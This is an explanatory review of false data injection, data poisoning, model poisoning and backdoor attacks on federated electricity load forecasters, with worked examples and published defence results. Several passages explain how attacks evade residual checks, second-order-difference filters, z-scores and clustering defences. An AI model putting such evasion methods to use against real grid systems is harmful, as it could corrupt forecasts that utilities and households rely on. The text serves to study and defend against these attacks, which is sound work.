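# False data injection against federated load forecasting, and the filtering of poisoned measurements

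## How federated load forecasting works and how false readings enter it

Load forecasting predicts how much electricity a building, a district or a whole grid will draw. Federated learning trains one prediction model across many data holders, called clients, which keep their records and exchange only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Together they let households, buildings or utilities share a forecaster without sharing meter readings.

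The training coordinator never sees the readings and so cannot check whether they are true. False data injection, the replacement of true measurements with false ones, can therefore spoil the forecasts of clients whose own data are sound. Researchers have measured this damage in simulations and tested filters that flag and replace suspect readings before training starts.

### What the forecasts are for and why the readings are private

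Short-term load forecasts reach from a few minutes to about a week ahead. Utilities use them to trade energy and to decide which power stations run (Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues, 2024, *Robustness Against Data Integrity Attacks in Decentralized Federated Load Forecasting*). A supplier also uses them to spot gaps between what its customers will draw and what it has bought. Such gaps typically lead to high imbalance costs and eventually to higher household prices, according to *Secure Federated Learning for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (2021). Inside a building, forecasts are used to decide when a battery charges and which appliances can shift to another hour.

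Good forecasts need detailed data. Smart meters take a reading every 1 to 60 minutes, according to *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025). At 15-minute intervals, a million meters produce about three terabytes a year. The same detail reveals when people are at home and which appliances they own. *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* (Zhang, Rath and colleagues, 2024) points out that a burglar could use it to choose when to break in. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold data, since a factory's load curve contains information about its production. *A review of federated learning in renewable energy applications* (Grataloup, Jonas and Meyer, 2024) describes an industry in which owners and manufacturers keep operating data to themselves.

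Adding together the data from many households before anyone looks at it would hide each household's use. Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* that it would also remove the patterns over time and between users that a forecaster needs. Federated learning is meant to preserve both this detail and the households' privacy.

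### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, federated averaging or FedAvg, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, with their photos and typed messages, but the steps are the same for meters:

1. A server holds the current shared model, with parameters w(t), and selects all the clients or a random fraction of them.
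2. The server sends w(t) to each selected client.
3. Each client k trains the model on its own records. It makes one or more passes through them and nudges the parameters in whatever direction reduces its own forecast error. The result is a local version, wₖ(t+1).
4. The client returns those parameters to the server. The readings stay where they are.
5. The server averages what it receives and begins the next round from the average.

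The averaging rule is

w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

where nₖ is the number of training examples at client k and n is the total over the clients taking part. Energy researchers often use a plain mean instead, (1/N) Σₖ wₖ(t+1) for N clients; both Sievers and colleagues and Shabbir and colleagues write it that way. The two rules agree when every client has an equally long record. When records differ in length, the original rule gives more influence to the client with more data, and the server usually has to take the client's word for how much that is.

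None of the five steps checks whether an update has been falsified. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems of a working system, but considered them outside the scope of their work. An attacker can also sometimes reconstruct client data from the exchanged parameters, so privacy is incomplete. In some designs, clients exchange parameters directly instead of through a server, which removes a single point of failure but still combines everyone's parameters.

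### False data injection in its original sense

The term is older than federated forecasting and first meant something narrower. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, an article that extends a conference paper of 2009, studied how a control centre works out the present condition of a transmission grid. The centre cannot observe every quantity it wants, so it infers them from meters. In the simplified linear version,

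z = Hx + e

where z is the list of meter readings, x the unknown state of the grid (mainly voltage angles), H a matrix that encodes the grid's layout and line properties, and e the measurement error. There are normally more meters than unknowns. The centre computes the state x̂ that fits the readings best and then looks at the residual, z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the best fit leaves unexplained. A broken meter contradicts its neighbours, the residual grows past a threshold, and the operators get a warning.

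Liu and colleagues showed that this check can miss an attack. If an attacker changes several readings together, by exactly the amounts that a shift to another physically possible state would have changed them, the false readings agree with one another. The residual stays the same, and the centre estimates a wrong state. In their simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control 10 meters to shift one chosen variable by a chosen amount.

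According to the article, the attacker must know the current layout of the grid, which changes with every maintenance job and is normally known only to the control centre. The attacker must also control meters that are often in guarded substations. The article's analysis used the linear approximation, but Xiao and Weng (2026) report in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that residual checks can also miss physically consistent false data under the full nonlinear equations.

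Research on load forecasting has adopted the term "false data injection" but little of this mechanism. A forecaster relates a client's load to its past load, the weather and the calendar. No matrix H links one household's load to its neighbours' readings, so an attacker doesn't need to know the grid's layout. A defender can't test readings against a physical law and has to compare them with past load patterns. Anomaly filters for forecasting therefore flag statistically unusual readings. Some use an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs familiar data well and unfamiliar data badly.

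### Four ways to corrupt a forecast

An attacker can falsify the live inputs of a trained forecaster. If the model predicts tomorrow's load from today's readings, false readings today will make tomorrow's forecast wrong. The attack affects only the client whose inputs are false, and its effect ends when the true readings return.

Data poisoning corrupts the historical data used to train the model. The error gets into the parameters, so the forecaster keeps making mistakes even when its inputs are clean. In a federation, the averaging step then spreads the effect to every client. An experiment that corrupts both training and test records mixes this effect with the previous one, so its error figures do not show how much of the harm would reach other clients.

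In model poisoning, the client alters the model parameters before sending them, so the attack needs no false readings. Zhang and colleagues list flipped gradients, large added noise and random weights as examples. Shabbir and colleagues also include replacing the whole shared model. The attacker is not limited to changes that training on plausible data could produce, and a filter that inspects only readings cannot detect the attack.

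A backdoor is a planted fault that appears only under a chosen condition. Sievers and colleagues use a set of hours of the day as the condition. Forecasts for other hours stay close to normal, so average accuracy gives little warning. Papers use the term slightly differently. Zhang and colleagues class backdoors as a kind of model poisoning, whereas Sievers and colleagues plant theirs through corrupted training data.

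Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could falsify readings at the meter or on the computers that store its measurements. The link between them is another possible point of attack. In a federation, a building's energy management system may both store the data and train the model, and the building's owner, a maintenance contractor or an intruder could change the records there. False readings can also occur without an attacker. Grataloup and colleagues give the example of a wind turbine with an unnoticed sensor fault, which trains its local model on faulty samples and can make the shared model worse for the other turbines. The averaging rule combines local models in the same way whether the bad data came from an attack or a fault.

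### Real intrusions and real deployments

Attackers have reached the kind of equipment that measures and reports power. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes coordinated attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. The intruder entered through internet-facing firewalls whose accounts had no second login factor. At most of the farms, the intruder then used a default account to load corrupted firmware onto the remote terminal units, the controllers that connect a substation with the distribution operator. The operators lost communication with the farms, but the farms continued to generate power.

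CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that the attacker also reached a second, smaller heat and power plant from a wind farm through the distribution operator's private cellular network. The network was meant to carry data between the operator and substations, but its settings allowed any connected device to contact any other.

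This is evidence only of access, since CERT Polska called the December attacks purely destructive and described broken devices rather than falsified measurements or poisoned models. Still, someone who can replace a remote terminal unit's firmware is well placed to change what it reports, so the access requirement that Liu and colleagues called nontrivial in 2011 was not much of an obstacle at these sites.

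Few federated forecasters are used outside the laboratory. Karisan, Rittipuakdee and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Federated Learning for Smart Energy Management in an Educational Building*, used one at a Thai university and report that peak load fell by 6.3% on average afterwards. This before-and-after figure comes from a single building, and the season or the timetable could also have affected it. *A Real-Time Implementation and Validation of Federated Learning for Grid Services*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, covers tests on real-time simulators with physical hardware attached. AI Sweden's *Federated machine learning for creating power load profiles* is an exploratory project connected with the Swedish grid operator's planning. For household solar forecasting, a related task, Mehran, Dorfinger and colleagues (2025) write in *CF-PV* that adoption "remains limited".

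There are no known cases of a utility running a federated load forecaster at scale, or of an attack on a working one. An attack might go unrecognised, though. Staff at the second Polish plant at first blamed their stoppage on a contractor's mistake, and a drop in forecast accuracy would raise less suspicion than a stopped turbine.

### How one client's error spreads, and how far

A simple forecaster might have one parameter, w, and predict today's load by multiplying yesterday's load by w. If each day resembles the last, honest clients learn w = 1. But if an attacker doubles the inputs in one client's training examples and leaves the targets unchanged, a load of 2 always appears to precede a load of 1, and that client learns w = 0.5.

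With N clients and a plain mean, the shared value is 1 − 0.5/N, which is 0.95 with ten clients, 0.9 with five and 0.75 with two. Every client, including those with perfect records, then forecasts 5%, 10% or 25% too low. The error shrinks as the group grows, and Sievers and colleagues found more damage in small groups of real buildings. Under the original weighted rule, the error depends on the poisoned client's share of the data. If that client is one of ten but holds 40% of the training examples, the shared value drops to 0.8.

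The figure of 0.95 assumes that every client trains until it reaches its own best value before the server averages. If each client instead takes one small step per round, the result changes. With a squared-error measure, each client's pull on the shared value is proportional to the mean square of its inputs, so the client with doubled inputs pulls four times as hard as an honest one. Over repeated rounds, the shared value settles where the pulls balance, at (9 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 13, or about 0.85. This change in the training setting alone makes the same false data move the shared value about three times as far from the honest value of 1. If the server samples only some clients in each round, the shared value will also vary from round to round, depending on whether the poisoned client took part.

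Neural networks are more complicated still, with thousands of parameters that act together, and a given shift in the parameters does not produce a proportional shift in the forecast. McMahan and colleagues warned that averaging the parameters of such models can give an arbitrarily bad result. They showed this with two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on 600 images. The averaged network performed far worse than either original when the two had started from different random parameters, but better than both when they had started from the same ones. Federated averaging benefits from this because all clients begin each round from the shared model. A client whose false data drive its parameters far from that starting point may weaken the benefit for the others, though only an experiment can establish by how much.

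Honest clients do not all learn w = 1 either. A bakery, a school and a flat have different load curves, and each pulls the shared model towards its own optimum. Grataloup and colleagues discuss this effect as client drift. If honest values already range from 0.6 to 1.3, a value of 0.5 looks like it came from another unusual customer. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) concludes that differences between clients' data make poisoning easier and weaken the usual defences.

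### Why some false readings do nothing

The size of a falsification is a poor guide to its effect. In the one-parameter forecaster, the value that fits a client's record best is

w = Σ xₜ xₜ₋₁ / Σ xₜ₋₁²

where xₜ is the load on day t. Multiply every reading by the same constant c and both sums grow by c², so w does not move. A meter that has always reported double the true load teaches the model the same rule as an honest one. (This holds for w alone. If the forecaster also added a fixed amount, that amount would grow by c.)

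Neural forecasters usually have a further protection of this sort, which their designers did not intend as one. Before training, min-max scaling converts each reading to

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. If each client uses its own minimum and maximum, a constant multiplier cancels, and the training data come out identical to the clean ones. The shared model cannot suffer. The client's own forecasts will still be c times too high once it converts them back into kilowatts. The cancellation fails if all clients share one scale, if the tampering begins partway through the record, or if the experimenter scales the data first and multiplies afterwards. Papers that report large effects from uniform scaling therefore need to state the order of these operations.

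A few large spikes have the opposite effect. Suppose a household's true load ranges from 0 to 4 kW, and three false readings among thousands are set to 40 kW. After scaling, the spikes are at 1 and every true reading falls between 0 and 0.1. A forecast error of 2 kW, half the normal range, shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 on the new scale, and its square from 0.25 to 0.0025. The difference between a quiet night and a busy evening then has little effect on the client's training, and the server averages the resulting parameters with those of clients for whom 0.1 still means a nearly idle house. Such spikes should also be the easiest false readings for a filter to find, so an attack that works mainly by distorting the scale is a lenient test of a defence.

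### Measures of accuracy and detection

Write y for the true load, ŷ for the forecast, and take means over all the points in the test set.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| MAE | mean of the absolute error, in the units of the load |
| RMSE | square root of the mean squared error, in the same units |
| MAPE | mean of the absolute error divided by the true load, in percent |
| R² | 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of y from its mean) |
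| Precision | false readings flagged / all readings flagged |
| Recall | false readings flagged / all false readings |
| False positive rate | true readings flagged / all true readings |
| Recovery rate | (attacked error − defended error) / (attacked error − clean error) |

RMSE gives more weight to large errors than MAE does and is never smaller than MAE. MAPE allows forecasts for a flat and a city to be compared, but it becomes very large when the true load is close to zero. This matters much more for an idle charging station or a solar panel at dusk than for a substation. R² is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse.

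Dividing both sums in the definition of R² by the number of test points gives an identity:

R² = 1 − RMSE² / variance of the target

The variance depends only on the test data, so RMSE² / (1 − R²) must be the same for every model tested on the same data. If a table lists one model with an RMSE of 20 and an R² of 0.75, the variance is 400 / 0.25 = 1,600. A second model with an RMSE of 30 must then have an R² of 1 − 900/1,600, or about 0.44. If the table lists 0.70, either the two models were tested on different data or one of the numbers is wrong. Averaging over several clients can make the results differ even when every number is correct, because the mean of several R² values is not the R² of the pooled data. Rounding also matters when R² is close to 1.

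Once the share of false readings is known, a filter's recall and false positive rate also determine its precision. Suppose 500 readings in 10,000 are false, and a filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. It catches 400 false readings and wrongly flags 190 of the 9,500 true ones, so its precision is 400/590, or 68%. If only 100 readings are false, the same filter's precision falls to 29%. Accuracy, the share of all readings that a filter classifies correctly, is the least informative measure here, because a filter that never flags anything would score 95% in the first case and 99% in the second. Some papers give an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both precision and recall are high.

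The recovery rate is the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that a defence regains. If an attack raises the MAPE from 4% to 10% and a filter brings it down to 5.5%, the filter has recovered 4.5 of the 6 points lost, or 75%. The same fraction works for R² with the signs reversed, because a higher R² is better. The rate depends on the measure used. If RMSE is 20 without an attack, 40 under attack and 30 with a defence, the recovery is 50% by RMSE but 58% by R², because R² depends on the squared error. The rate can exceed 100% if the defended model is more accurate than the clean one. If the attack did little harm, the denominator is so small that the rate means almost nothing.

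## The first experiments with corrupted load records

In the first experiments, researchers trained a single forecaster, without federation, on a load history containing some false readings and measured how much worse its forecasts became. They usually called the tampering a "data integrity attack", which here means the same as false data injection.

### Altering readings at random

Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) compared four kinds of model in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*. Hong (2017) called it the first paper in load forecasting to address cybersecurity formally, in a blog post of the same title. The data came from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012, a public set of hourly load and temperature records from 20 zones. The researchers multiplied randomly chosen load readings by random factors, trained each model on the corrupted data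 and forecast the load a year ahead. They gave each model the actual temperatures for the forecast year so that errors in weather forecasts would not affect the comparison.

Of the four models tested, support vector regression was the most robust to corrupted load records. It ignores errors below a set tolerance and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size. Ordinary linear regression was a close second, a neural network came third, and fuzzy interaction regression, whose coefficients are ranges instead of single numbers, was the least robust. All four failed when the attack was large.

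Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, show how large, at least for two of the four. They trained on the summed load of all 20 zones in 2005 and 2006 and tested on 2007. In one series of tests, they altered between 40% and 90% of the training readings, raising them by 50% on average with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and repeated each test ten times. They left the test data clean, and the models' inputs were the calendar and the temperature, not recent load, so any extra error must have come from the corrupted training data.

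Without an attack, linear regression had a MAPE of 5.2% and support vector regression 6.3%. With 40% of the readings altered, the errors were 17.4% and 6.9%, and with 60% altered, they were 27.4% and 12.9%. If a forecast stops being useful at a MAPE of about 10%, linear regression had already failed at the lowest level tested, and support vector regression failed somewhere between 50% and 60%. Support vector regression was more resistant to the attack but less accurate on clean data from 18 mostly residential zones, where its average error was 8.4%, against 7.0% for linear regression.

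The linear regression results are easy to predict. Least squares learns an average, and raising 40% of the readings by an average of 50% lifts that average by 20%, so the forecasts should be about 20% too high. At every share of altered readings from 40% to 90%, the measured error is two to three percentage points below the share multiplied by the average increase. The share alone is therefore a poor guide to the error unless the direction of the changes is also known. When Luo and colleagues changed 70% of the readings by amounts spread evenly between −90% and +90%, linear regression had an error of only 6.9%, compared with 60.1% when the changes ranged from 0 to +180%.

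Even the mildest of these attacks changes about 7,000 hourly readings, which suggests an intruder with unrestricted access to the utility's database. In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) chose their changes deliberately instead of at random, and corrupted both linear regression and neural-network forecasters even when outlier detection was in place. *Data Poisoning*, a review by Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), reports that the attack worked whether it altered the load records, the temperature records or both. The review also found much less research on poisoned training data in power systems than on false inputs to trained models, and attributed the gap to an assumption that training is secure.

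### Regression that resists outliers

One early remedy was to change how the model counts its errors. Suppose a forecaster must pick one number for the load at 6 p.m., given readings from five similar days of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 kW. The best choice is 12, whether it minimises the squared errors or the absolute ones. Now someone changes the 14 to 64:

| Estimate | Sum of absolute errors | Sum of squared errors |
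|---|---|---|
| 12 kW | 56 | 2,710 |
| 22 kW | 84 | 2,210 |

Squared error is now smallest at 22, the new mean, although four of the five readings are far below it. Absolute error is still smallest at 12, the median. A false reading of 640 would raise the mean to 137 and leave the median unchanged. But if three of the five readings are false, as in 10, 11, 62, 63 and 64, the median rises to 62.

After their benchmark, Luo, Hong and Fang proposed three robust models (Hong, 2018, *Robust regression models for load forecasting*). One was L1 regression, which minimises absolute error. The other two were versions of iteratively reweighted least squares, which fits an ordinary regression, gives less weight to the readings that fit badly, and refits until the result settles.

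Jiao, Tang and colleagues describe the statistician Peter Huber's classic weighting rule in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*. A reading keeps its full weight of 1 if its residual e, measured in standard deviations, is no larger than 1.345 in magnitude. Beyond that, the weight is 1.345/|e|, so a reading four standard deviations from the fit gets about a third of the full weight. The standard deviation is estimated from the median absolute residual so that a few huge errors can't inflate it.

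The 2022 paper by Luo and colleagues added a weighted form of support vector regression. This method first runs an L1 regression, then gives less weight to readings whose errors are far from typical, and finally fits a curved surface to the weighted data. The table shows the average MAPE of the three approaches, in percent, under the attack that raised readings by 50% on average.

| Readings altered | Reweighted least squares | L1 regression | Weighted support vector regression |
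|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 10.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 21.9 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 29.2 | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 35.3 | 31.2 | 19.3 |
| 90% | 41.0 | 39.6 | 32.1 |

When 40% of the readings were altered, ordinary regression had more than tripled its error, but the robust methods had lost no accuracy. L1 regression's error passed 10% when about 60% of the readings were altered, roughly where the five-number example would suggest. About one alteration in six was a reduction, so at that point about half of all readings were too high. By 80%, every method had failed, including the newest.

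The threshold again depends on the attack. With an average increase of 75%, the weighted method already had an error of 12.0% with 60% of readings altered. An attack with more variable changes can also be weaker. With 70% of readings altered and an average increase of 50%, raising the standard deviation from 25 to 150 percentage points cut the L1 error from 31.8% to 6.8%, because many more of the changes were reductions, which offset the increases. Ordinary regression stayed near 32% throughout.

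L1 regression has nothing to tune, but reweighted least squares needs a threshold beyond which it discounts readings. The best threshold depends on how much of the data is false, which the user doesn't know. Jiao and colleagues replaced Huber's fixed threshold with a percentile, so that the regression always discounts a chosen share of the readings, the ones that fit worst. Their version beat Huber's when the attack altered many readings or changed them a lot, but someone still has to choose the share. Jiao, Tang and colleagues next described an adaptive method in *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression*.

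### Rules for finding odd readings

Robust regression gives suspect readings less weight but leaves them in the record, whereas anomaly detection flags them for removal or replacement. *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting* (Yue, Hong and Wang, 2019) presents an anomaly detection project funded by the US Department of Energy.

Jiao and colleagues divide the early detectors into two families. Descriptive methods use only the properties of the load series. One sets upper and lower limits with Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that no more than 1/k² of any set of numbers is more than k standard deviations from the mean. At five standard deviations that is at most 4%, whatever the shape of the distribution. Another uses the second-order difference,

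xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁

which is zero on a straight line and large at a spike. The readings 10, 11 and 12 give 0, while 10, 20 and 12 give −18.

An attacker can keep the second-order difference small by changing the record gradually. In the "ramping" attack that Jiao and colleagues simulated, the false increase grows steadily over several hours and then shrinks again. Suppose the true load is a flat 100, and the false increase grows by 5 each hour for ten hours, then shrinks by 5 each hour back to zero. The record is 50% too high at its peak, but the second-order difference is never larger than 10, and it is zero everywhere except at the start, the peak and the end. On a real load curve, which already bends in the morning and evening, a kink of that size might go unnoticed.

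Model-based detectors fit a forecaster, then flag readings far from its predictions. Some use a fixed threshold, and others update it as new data arrive. But the forecaster may itself have learned from false readings. In the five-number example with three false values, the mean is 42. The two true readings are 31 and 32 away from it and the false ones only 20 to 22, so a detector built on the mean would flag the true readings first.

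### The first federated tests

The work described so far assumes a defender who holds the whole load history. Luo and colleagues had 17,520 hourly readings from two years and could compare each with all the others. A federated server with ten clients receives ten sets of parameters per round but no readings. Each client can run a robust regression or a rule-based check on its own records, but a malicious client has no reason to do so, and the server cannot confirm that any client did.

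Federation also changes which attacks are visible, and neither local checks nor server checks are enough alone. If all of one client's records are false, no local method can find a clean majority among them, but the server may detect one odd model among ten. If instead someone raises 40% of the readings at every client, all ten models will be wrong in the same direction and none will stand out, but a local L1 regression would probably repair most of the damage.

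Qureshi, Kim, Lee and Lee appear to have run the first attacks on a federated load forecaster. Their three-page workshop paper, *On the Performance Impact of Poisoning Attacks on Load Forecasting in Federated Learning* (2021), tested two attacks and raised questions for discussion. It cites hourly load data from PJM, which operates a large transmission grid in the eastern United States. A longer paper, Qureshi, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Poisoning Attacks against Federated Learning in Load Forecasting of Smart Energy*, used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences, as its forecaster. Its first experiment measured how federation affected accuracy without an attacker, and the later ones added the attacks and a defence.

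The two attacks were sign flipping, which reverses the sign of values, and additive noise, which adds random numbers to them. Agah and colleagues say the attacks target the weights that compromised clients send to the server. By that description both are model poisoning, although Sievers and colleagues call the same work data poisoning. The distinction affects how much harm one client can do. In the one-parameter forecaster, where honest clients learn w = 1, a single client out of ten that sends −1 lowers the average to 0.8. In the simplest version of that example, the client with doubled inputs lowered it only to 0.95. Random noise is weaker and less steady. If one client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten varies around its honest value with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it may be too high in one round and too low in another.

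Qureshi and colleagues defended the forecaster with spectral clustering. This method scores how similar each pair of client models is and treats the clients as a network in which similar ones have strong links. It then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from those links to find a split that cuts mostly weak links. With the similarity score exp(−(wᵢ − wⱼ)²), for instance, two clients at 1.0 and 1.05 score almost 1, while clients at 1 and −1 score 0.02, which makes them easy to separate. The algorithm does not identify which group is honest, so a server that drops the smaller group assumes that attackers are a minority.

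The 2022 paper reports that the defence raised forecasting accuracy by 175.9% under sign flipping and by 174.8% under additive noise. These percentages are hard to interpret alone. They can't be reductions in error, since no error can fall by more than 100%. If "accuracy" is a score with a maximum of 100%, the sign-flipping attack must have pushed it down to 36% or less, because the defence multiplied it by 2.76. If the figure is instead the reduction in error divided by the defended error, a defended MAPE of 5% would correspond to 13.8% without the defence.

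Neither reading gives a recovery rate, because calculating one also requires the accuracy before the attack. Suppose the error was 13.8% under attack and 5% with the defence. The defence would have removed 95% of the added error if the clean error was 4.5%, but only 75% if it was 2%. The percentages do support the more modest conclusion that both attacks did serious damage and clustering undid a good part of it.

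Clustering may cope less well with false readings than with sign-flipped models, which differ greatly from honest ones. In the earlier example of varied customers, honest values ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 and the client with false readings learned 0.5. That client's similarity to the honest client at 0.6 is 0.99, while the similarity between the two most different honest clients is only 0.61. A clustering method would group the poisoned client with its honest neighbour, and might well split the honest clients from one another first. Later researchers studied false readings more than false parameters, tried optimised as well as random changes, and added filters that clean the data before training.

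## Inverted daily load curves at ten simulated PJM clients

In January 2024, Shabbir, Manzoor and two colleagues presented *Resilience of Federated Learning Against False Data Injection Attacks in Energy Forecasting*, a conference paper on two simple attacks, scaling (multiplying readings by a factor) and random noise. Shabbir and colleagues later wrote that the damage stayed with the attacked client and had minimal effect on the shared model.

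This is roughly what one would expect, because min-max scaling at each client cancels a constant multiplier and random noise partly averages out. The group then designed an attack to reach the shared model while leaving simple statistics almost unchanged.

### Turning rises into falls

Shabbir, Manzoor and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable and Lightweight Defense Framework for Resource Constraint Federated Learning*, named it the "adversarial flipping attack". In the falsified record, the load falls wherever it really rose and rises wherever it really fell. Write Xₜ for the true reading at hour t and Yₜ for the false one. The published formula has two branches:

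Yₜ = Yₜ₋₁ − (Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁) if Xₜ > Xₜ₋₁

Yₜ = Yₜ₋₁ + (Xₜ₋₁ − Xₜ) if Xₜ ≤ Xₜ₋₁

Without the brackets, both branches read Yₜ₋₁ − Xₜ + Xₜ₋₁, so there is really only one rule: subtract the true change. Adding up these steps from the start of the day gives Yₜ = Y₀ − (Xₜ − X₀). If the false day starts at the true first reading, then Y₀ = X₀ and

Yₜ = 2X₀ − Xₜ

This is a reflection about the day's first reading. A load 5 MW above that reading becomes a load 5 MW below it. A short day of four readings shows the effect:

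| | True day | Flipped day |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 20, 22, 30, 26 | 20, 18, 10, 14 |
| Mean | 24.5 | 15.5 |
| Median | 24 | 16 |
| Standard deviation | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Highest minus lowest | 10 | 10 |

Shabbir and colleagues say that traditional methods such as the mean, the median and the z-score (a reading's distance from the mean in standard deviations) cannot detect the attack. They are right about the z-score within a single day, since a reflection reverses its sign but not its size. The second-order difference, which catches spikes, also keeps its size. But the mean changes by 2(X₀ − mean), here a drop of 9, or 37%. Anyone who compared the day's mean with those of the previous week would notice the drop.

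A flipped day has about the same mean as the original only if the first reading is close to that mean. For example, readings of 24, 20, 30 and 22 have a mean of 24, and so do the flipped readings of 24, 28, 18 and 26. The first reading is taken around midnight, when load is usually below the daily average, so most flipped days would have a mean that is too low.

Even when the attack preserves the mean, it can be detected from the order of the readings. The correlation between a day's curve and its reflection is exactly −1, so an evening peak becomes an evening trough. Comparing each day's shape with the usual shape for that weekday is hardly more complicated than calculating a z-score. Shabbir and colleagues plotted the distribution of one client's readings before and after the attack and judged the differences minimal, but such a plot ignores the order of the readings.

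The formula also leaves out when the reflection restarts. Shabbir and colleagues write that the attack targets daily values, which suggests that it restarts each day. Without a daily restart, the attack would reflect the whole record about a single reading. The regional load in their experiment ranged from 19,255 to 56,609 MW, so if the first reading were 30,000 MW, the highest true load would become 3,391 MW, which a simple lower limit would catch.

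### Ten clients from one region

The experiment used PJME, a public hourly record of load in PJM's eastern region. Each of the ten simulated clients had 14,537 readings, exactly a tenth of the 145,370 in the full series. The clients therefore appear to be ten pieces of one region's history, each about 20 months long, rather than ten different places. Shabbir and colleagues write that the clients' records start on 1 January 2017, but ten separate pieces of one series cannot all start on the same date. Clients like these should learn much more similar models than a school, a bakery and a block of flats would.

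Each client trained a small neural network with layers of 100, 50 and 1 neurons. Its five inputs were the load an hour, a day and a week earlier, and the average load over the past day and the past week. The clients made five passes through their data in each round, for up to 100 rounds.

The attacker could change a client's test data as well as its training data. But the researchers tested the shared model on a pool of 10% of every client's data, which they set aside before training began and which the attacker could not change. The model's error should therefore reflect damage to forecasts of true load. The table gives this error as MAPE, in percent, for two series of attacks. The attacker flipped a growing share of a single client's readings in one series, and all the readings of a growing share of the clients in the other.

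| Share attacked | One client's readings | Clients, all readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 10% | 3.05 | 12.32 |
| 30% | 4.66 | 14.43 |
| 50% | 5.95 | 18.20 |
| 70% | 6.79 | 21.25 |
| 80% | 11.34 | 22.47 |
| 100% | 12.32 | 24.53 |

Fully flipping one client raised the error by 9.6 points, and flipping the other nine added only 12.2 more. Plain averaging would suggest a more even rise, since each client has a tenth of the influence. The single-client series also jumps from 6.79% to 11.34% between 70% and 80%, which the researchers do not explain.

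The effect of that first client is also much larger than the formula would suggest. Suppose a linear forecaster, xₜ = a + b·xₜ₋₁, fits the true readings. Substituting the reflection gives

yₜ = [2X₀(1 − b) − a] + b·yₜ₋₁

Inverting the load curve leaves the slope b unchanged, because a load that stays close to its previous value still does so when inverted. Only the constant changes, falling from 2.45 to 1.55 for a true mean of 24.5, a first reading of 20 and b = 0.9. If one of ten clients has an inverted curve, averaging over all ten lowers every forecast by 0.09, less than 0.4% of the mean load.

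So most of the 9.6 points must come from something this model leaves out. The first reading changes from day to day, so today's flipped load no longer has its normal relation to the flipped loads of yesterday and last week. The neural network is also nonlinear, and may forecast poorly at load levels it rarely sees. Testing these possibilities separately would show whether the attack is powerful in general or only against this forecaster.

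Shabbir and colleagues also tried a form of model poisoning that multiplies the weights in the network's first two layers by −1. With one attacker in ten, the error rose to 4.3%, less than when one client flipped its data. The error was 29.2% with two attackers and 69.5% with five. When one client flipped its data and two others flipped their weights, the error was 36.8%.

### Screening clients by their average weight

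The defence, CBAA-FedAvg (centroid-based anomaly-aware federated averaging), works on the server and needs only the parameters that clients send:

1. The server rounds each parameter to 8 bits. It raises anything below −1 to −1, lowers anything above 0.992 to 0.992, and moves everything else to the nearest multiple of 1/128.
2. For each client, it averages the parameters within each layer and then averages the layer means. A network with about 5,700 parameters becomes a single number.
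3. It sorts these numbers into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each client to the nearer of two centres, moves the centres to the middle of their clusters and repeats until nothing changes.
4. It compares the distance between the two centres with the distance from each centre to its farthest member. If the centres are farther apart than either of those distances, the server drops the smaller cluster and averages the rest. Otherwise it averages all the clients, as in ordinary FedAvg.
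5. It ends training once the shared model's error has stopped improving for 25 rounds.

The published results, again as MAPE in percent, are close to perfect:

| Clients attacked | Flipped weights, FedAvg | Flipped weights, CBAA-FedAvg | Flipped data, FedAvg | Flipped data, CBAA-FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.26 | 2.70 | 12.28 | 2.72 |
| 20% | 29.22 | 2.71 | 13.32 | 2.73 |
| 30% | 37.29 | 2.66 | 14.14 | 2.72 |
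| 40% | 48.88 | 2.72 | 16.76 | 2.72 |
| 50% | 69.48 | 2.71 | 18.94 | 2.75 |

The clean error is 2.71%, so the recovery rate is at least 99.7% in every row. Spectral clustering and ZeKoC, a method that repeatedly splits and merges clusters of clients, also had errors of about 2.70%. CBAA-FedAvg was faster, taking 6 minutes against 11 for spectral clustering and 16 for ZeKoC. All three methods recovered almost fully, which suggests that these attackers were easy to separate from honest clients.

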